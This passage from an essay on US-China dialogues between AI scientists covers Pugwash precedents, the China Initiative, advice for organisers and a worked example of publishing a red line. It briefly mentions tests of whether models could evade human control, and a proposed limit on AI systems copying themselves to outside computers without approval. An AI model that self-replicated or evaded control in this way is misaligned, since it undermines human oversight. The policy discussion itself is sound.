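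Company secrets can also limit what governments will accept. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the United States rejected a way of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it might have exposed proprietary information. For the same reason, an American official could support a limit on AI but refuse the inspections that would make it credible.

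Officials also have other ways to talk, since the two governments held formal talks on AI in May 2024 and resumed them in September 2026. In this respect the dialogues are more like Pugwash in the 1970s than in 1957. The dialogues can still help with details the governments have not worked out, such as what counts as an incident.

American and Chinese AI scientists also have contact with each other outside the dialogues. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-authors. Microsoft opened a research institute in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field. A Chinese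 researcher at an AI dialogue may once have shared an office with an American participant, whereas Soviet physicists rarely visited the West in 1957.

Pugwash's record gives only limited hope that governments will listen to scientists. The ABM Treaty, its best case, came eight years after Millionshchikov first showed signs of changing his mind, and the scientists may not have been decisive. Eight years is a very long time in AI. A government that accepts the scientists' advice must also get companies to follow it.

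Guest and colleagues studied Pugwash to advise the organisers of AI dialogues. They acknowledge that lessons from decades ago may no longer apply, but they think the Soviet Union may be a better guide than Cold War China to China's present relationship with the United States.

### The old grounds for distrust

Money has been a smaller problem for the AI dialogues than it was for Pugwash. None of their known donors has Eaton's influence or his friendships, and the Packard Foundation publishes its grants. Guest and colleagues think Eaton's money damaged Pugwash's credibility in America, and they recommend funding from foundations without strong ties to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish policy. They should also have recommended that the foundations have no stake in AI. A donor with a large holding in one of the leading companies could do as much damage as Eaton did, because critics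 already suspect the companies of seeking rules that suit them.

Suspicion of delegates chosen by the state carries over in a weaker form. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government connections than Americans, and think this may limit what they can say. In 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's leading developers, was a quasi-government organisation that received money from the central and city governments. But Western scientists can compare what a Chinese colleague tells them with his published work, and many have known him for years. Yao and Zhang also helped to found IDAIS, whereas the Soviet Communist Party sent Topchiev to Pugwash. Chinese officials may well have approved of their taking part, but approval gives officials less control than writing the participants' instructions would.

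Western insiders are a bigger credibility problem in AI dialogues than they were at Pugwash. Wiesner had to keep his government's secrets, but he had no financial stake in missiles. An engineer from an AI company has to keep her employer's secrets and may also gain or lose money from the rule under discussion. If she argues for strict testing, a critic can say that her employer can afford the tests and its smaller rivals can't; if she argues against it, that her employer wants to avoid the expense. Organisers could invite only academics and retired people, but then perhaps nobody in the room would know how the newest systems work.

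Silence about persecuted colleagues has done little damage to the AI dialogues' credibility so far, because no persecuted AI researcher is as well known as Sakharov was, but that could change quickly. Guest and colleagues suggest that facilitators ask participants to set aside wider disagreements about the United States and China, though they admit this is a difficult trade-off. A dialogue might one day have to respond to the arrest of a member in Shanghai or the prosecution of one in Boston. If it protested about only one, people in the other country would have good reason to call it biased.

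The charge of partisanship is probably stronger against AI dialogues than it was against Pugwash in its early years. Americans disagree about whether to regulate AI at all, and advocates can rely less on science to defend themselves. During the dispute over Star Wars, Jastrow could test the critics' count of satellites with a map and a pin. No comparable check can show whether people would stay in control of a machine much cleverer than they are, so opponents can more easily dismiss a warning as politics. Guest and colleagues recommend inviting people with a range of views about the other country, including hawks. This is good advice, partly because a known hawk who supports a limit is harder to dismiss.

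AI dialogues also carry a risk of leaks that Pugwash seldom faced, because some safety methods improve a system's performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training a model with people's feedback on its answers, which can make it both safer and more capable. Guest and colleagues think that meetings add little to this risk, because researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it. Their argument applies better to academic research than to company secrets. In this respect, an AI dialogue with company engineers is closer to the exchanges between weapons laboratories, which Congress attacked in the Cox Report, than to a Pugwash conference.

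### The China Initiative and its effects

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in late 2018 to counter Chinese espionage. The South China Morning Post reported in 2023 that officials had investigated at least 150 scientists and charged two dozen, so about five in six were never charged. According to the American Institute of Physics, prosecutors in the academic cases typically accused researchers of failing to report Chinese affiliations. The department argued that people who hid these affiliations were deliberately exploiting their employers and the agencies that funded them.

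Some of the prosecutions succeeded, including that of the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, but several of the best known collapsed. *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026) recounts that in September 2021 a court acquitted Anming Hu, whom prosecutors had accused of misleading NASA. The case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, ended in January 2022 after 371 days. Even a failed prosecution could be ruinous. Freedom House reports that Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, borrowed hundreds of thousands of dollars from relatives and fellow church members to pay his lawyers.

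The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022, citing a perception that it unfairly portrayed people of Chinese origin as disloyal, according to Physics World.

In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues examined whether the China Initiative had affected scientists of Chinese descent. They used the affiliations on more than 200 million scientific papers to trace who had left the United States, and surveyed more than 1,300 researchers. According to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, departures rose by 75 per cent after the initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The summary also reports that 61 per cent of survey respondents had considered leaving and 45 per cent were avoiding applications for federal grants.

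The initiative was probably not the only cause of the departures. The number leaving had been growing since at least 2010, Chinese universities were recruiting actively, and the pandemic disrupted plans after 2020. People who felt threatened may also have been more likely to answer the survey. But better jobs in China don't easily explain the reluctance to apply for grants, because the people who were reluctant were still working in America.

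Parallel investigations by the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, seem to have had similar effects. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* draws on publication records and interviews with 12 scientists. Scientists who had previously worked with Chinese colleagues published less in the life sciences after the investigations began. Most of those interviewed were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. The interview sample was small, most of the scientists were senior, and few if any worked on AI. Still, their caution suggests that American scientists may be hard to recruit for a meeting in Beijing.

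The initiative could return in some form. In September 2025 a House committee approved a spending package with instructions to restore its policies, but lawmakers removed the instructions in January 2026 after 82 groups supported a letter of protest. In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, told a panel that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0" and that most investigations had not yet moved towards formal charges (Samson, 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). Fisher was speaking to a group that defends Asian American scholars, and his claim is hard to check while the investigations remain private.

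Supporters of tougher enforcement are responding to a real problem. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes a Chinese campaign that combines hacking, theft by employees and "technology transfer disguised as collaboration". If this is right, investigators can't ignore collaboration altogether. But attending a public dialogue is not good evidence of espionage, because someone secretly passing on technology has little reason to sign a statement about AI safety.

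The legal risk for an American participant therefore comes mostly from failing to report things such as a visiting post at Tsinghua or a lecture fee. The risk to participants' careers is wider and uneven. A famous professor in Montreal risks very little by going to Shanghai, but a young Chinese-born researcher in Ohio who depends on federal grants risks much more, even though she may understand both countries better than any other participant.

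Chinese participants have to satisfy a government with more power over universities and companies than the American government has. In early 2025 American newspapers reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. A Chinese participant who criticised his government's use of AI could also expect more serious trouble at home than an American would.

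### Advice for organisers

The fullest published advice comes from Guest and colleagues, who drew on Pugwash, handbooks for Track II diplomacy and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for altering DNA. Much of their advice would have been familiar to Rotblat, such as protecting speakers' identities, leaving time for meals and excursions, and splitting into small groups when the full group is stuck. They also recommend explaining to participants how little influence some of the others have. Otherwise an American may feel betrayed when a Chinese laboratory does something its own scientist argued against.

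The advice to invite scientists from other countries involves a trade-off. Their presence makes a dialogue look less like a private negotiation between rivals, but most other countries with strong AI research are American allies, so a meeting with many of their scientists may look biased against China. Guest and colleagues suggest meeting in Singapore or Switzerland. They also suggest a shared glossary of technical terms, which the nuclear scientists found useful too.

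They also advise against spending much time on military uses of AI, because discussing them encourages people to think about winning. This advice made sense for a new group of computer scientists in 2023, but it makes less sense now that the most specific commitments Washington and Beijing have announced concern nuclear weapons and other military decisions. A group that avoided the subject would have little to offer the officials who must turn those commitments into rules.

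The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that published this advice, has also listed subjects that scientists can discuss without giving much away. Its *Topics for Track IIs* distinguishes spreading knowledge of how to build a dangerous system from revealing how capable a country's systems already are. The list includes lessons from regulation, how accidents could happen, ways to detect unusual behaviour in a model, and red lines.

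Bucknall and colleagues asked whether joint work might advance dangerous capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm. They applied these questions to four kinds of research and judged that rivals could more easily cooperate on methods of verifying claims about AI and on shared protocols, such as a common definition of an incident, than on shared infrastructure or model testing.

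Verification is easier because the two sides can agree beforehand on what to reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory with cameras of a fixed resolution. An equivalent for AI might confirm how much computing power a company used to train a model without disclosing how the model works. The main danger is that one side could hide a flaw in the method and later use it to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these methods openly and paying people to find flaws.

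The two lists do not fully agree. IAPS considers it fairly safe to share technical details of tests for whether a model could evade human control, while Bucknall and colleagues place testing among the harder subjects. Both can be right, because testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon involves far more sensitive information than testing whether it disobeys. Two of the 2025 paper's contributors worked for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, and Bengio also contributed, so they had an interest in finding something that rivals could safely do together. But they described the risks specifically enough for a sceptic to argue with them.

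### Publishing a red line: a worked example

Suppose eight American scientists, eight Chinese scientists and four from elsewhere meet for three days in Singapore. Two of the Americans work for AI companies, and a third was born in China and has a federal grant. Three of the Chinese scientists work for state laboratories. By the last evening, all 20 privately agree that no AI system should copy itself to outside computers without human approval. They have to decide whether to publish this, and under whose name.

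If the dialogue issues the statement itself, the public gets a simple message that experts from both countries agree. Chinese participants have some protection because nobody can tell who proposed the wording. Officials in Beijing can also quote the statement when it suits them. But an official in Washington who dislikes international regulation may distrust the whole organisation, including members who came only to discuss testing. Scoville made this complaint about Pugwash in 1964. Other scientists may hesitate to attend next time, because people will assume they support whatever the dialogue publishes.

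Suppose instead that individuals sign, and 14 of the 20 do. Newspapers will give the text more coverage if some of the names are famous. An official in Washington may be impressed by an American signatory who usually takes a hard line on China. Fellow scientists can attend later meetings without seeming to endorse the text. But if the organisers have published the full list of participants, anyone can identify the six who did not sign: the two company employees, the three from state laboratories and the Chinese-born American. Readers may conclude that these six opposed the red line, when in fact they agreed with it but feared trouble at work. Officials in Beijing will also know which Chinese scientists signed without waiting for approval.

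As a partial solution, Guest and colleagues suggest naming only some participants and saying openly that others attended. This gives the unnamed participants some protection from the public, but probably not from their governments, which can usually find out who was there.

If the group publishes nothing, its members can still report the agreement to officials and companies. Each government can consider the idea without appearing to give in to the other, and the six cautious participants can speak as freely as the rest. But the public learns nothing, and may suspect the worst if a journalist discovers the meeting. Scientists elsewhere also don't learn that their foreign colleagues share their concern. Guest and colleagues consider that knowledge important because American and Chinese developers may each neglect precautions, believing the other side will never take them. Reporting privately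 also works only if the members have somebody to tell, and few of the scientists in IDAIS have direct access to the White House.

Individual signatures with a partial list of participants are probably the best choice for a general principle that scientists have already defended in public. Private discussion is better suited to the harder question of how a foreign inspector could check that a company was observing the limit, because officials and companies would need room to change their positions before anyone committed them to an answer.

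### Separate organisations

Another possibility is to have one body publish statements and campaign for them while a separate body meets privately and publishes nothing. IDAIS and the Brookings–Tsinghua talks already divide the work roughly this way, though nobody seems to have planned it. An official who dislikes the Venice statement can talk to Hass or Edelman without seeming to approve of it.

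The separation works only if different people run the two bodies. Russell led both CND and Pugwash's Continuing Committee, so outsiders had little reason to treat them as unconnected. AI dialogues face a similar difficulty, because few senior scientists have contacts in both countries and are trusted by colleagues there, and organisers of both kinds of meeting would want the same people. The private body might also work less well without public conferences. The Soviet-American study group relied on acquaintances its members had made at Pugwash.

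A body that met in private would find it harder to show donors that it was achieving anything, and harder to defend itself against the charge of secret negotiation. Paul Berg, the main organiser of Asilomar, thought that inviting journalists had made the biologists' recommendations more legitimate, because nobody could say that a closed group had imposed them. Privacy is also risky for researchers with ties to China. The organisers may promise not to publish attendees' names, but an American participant should still tell her university about the trip and who paid for it. Under the China Initiative, an unreported connection could become the basis of a criminal case.
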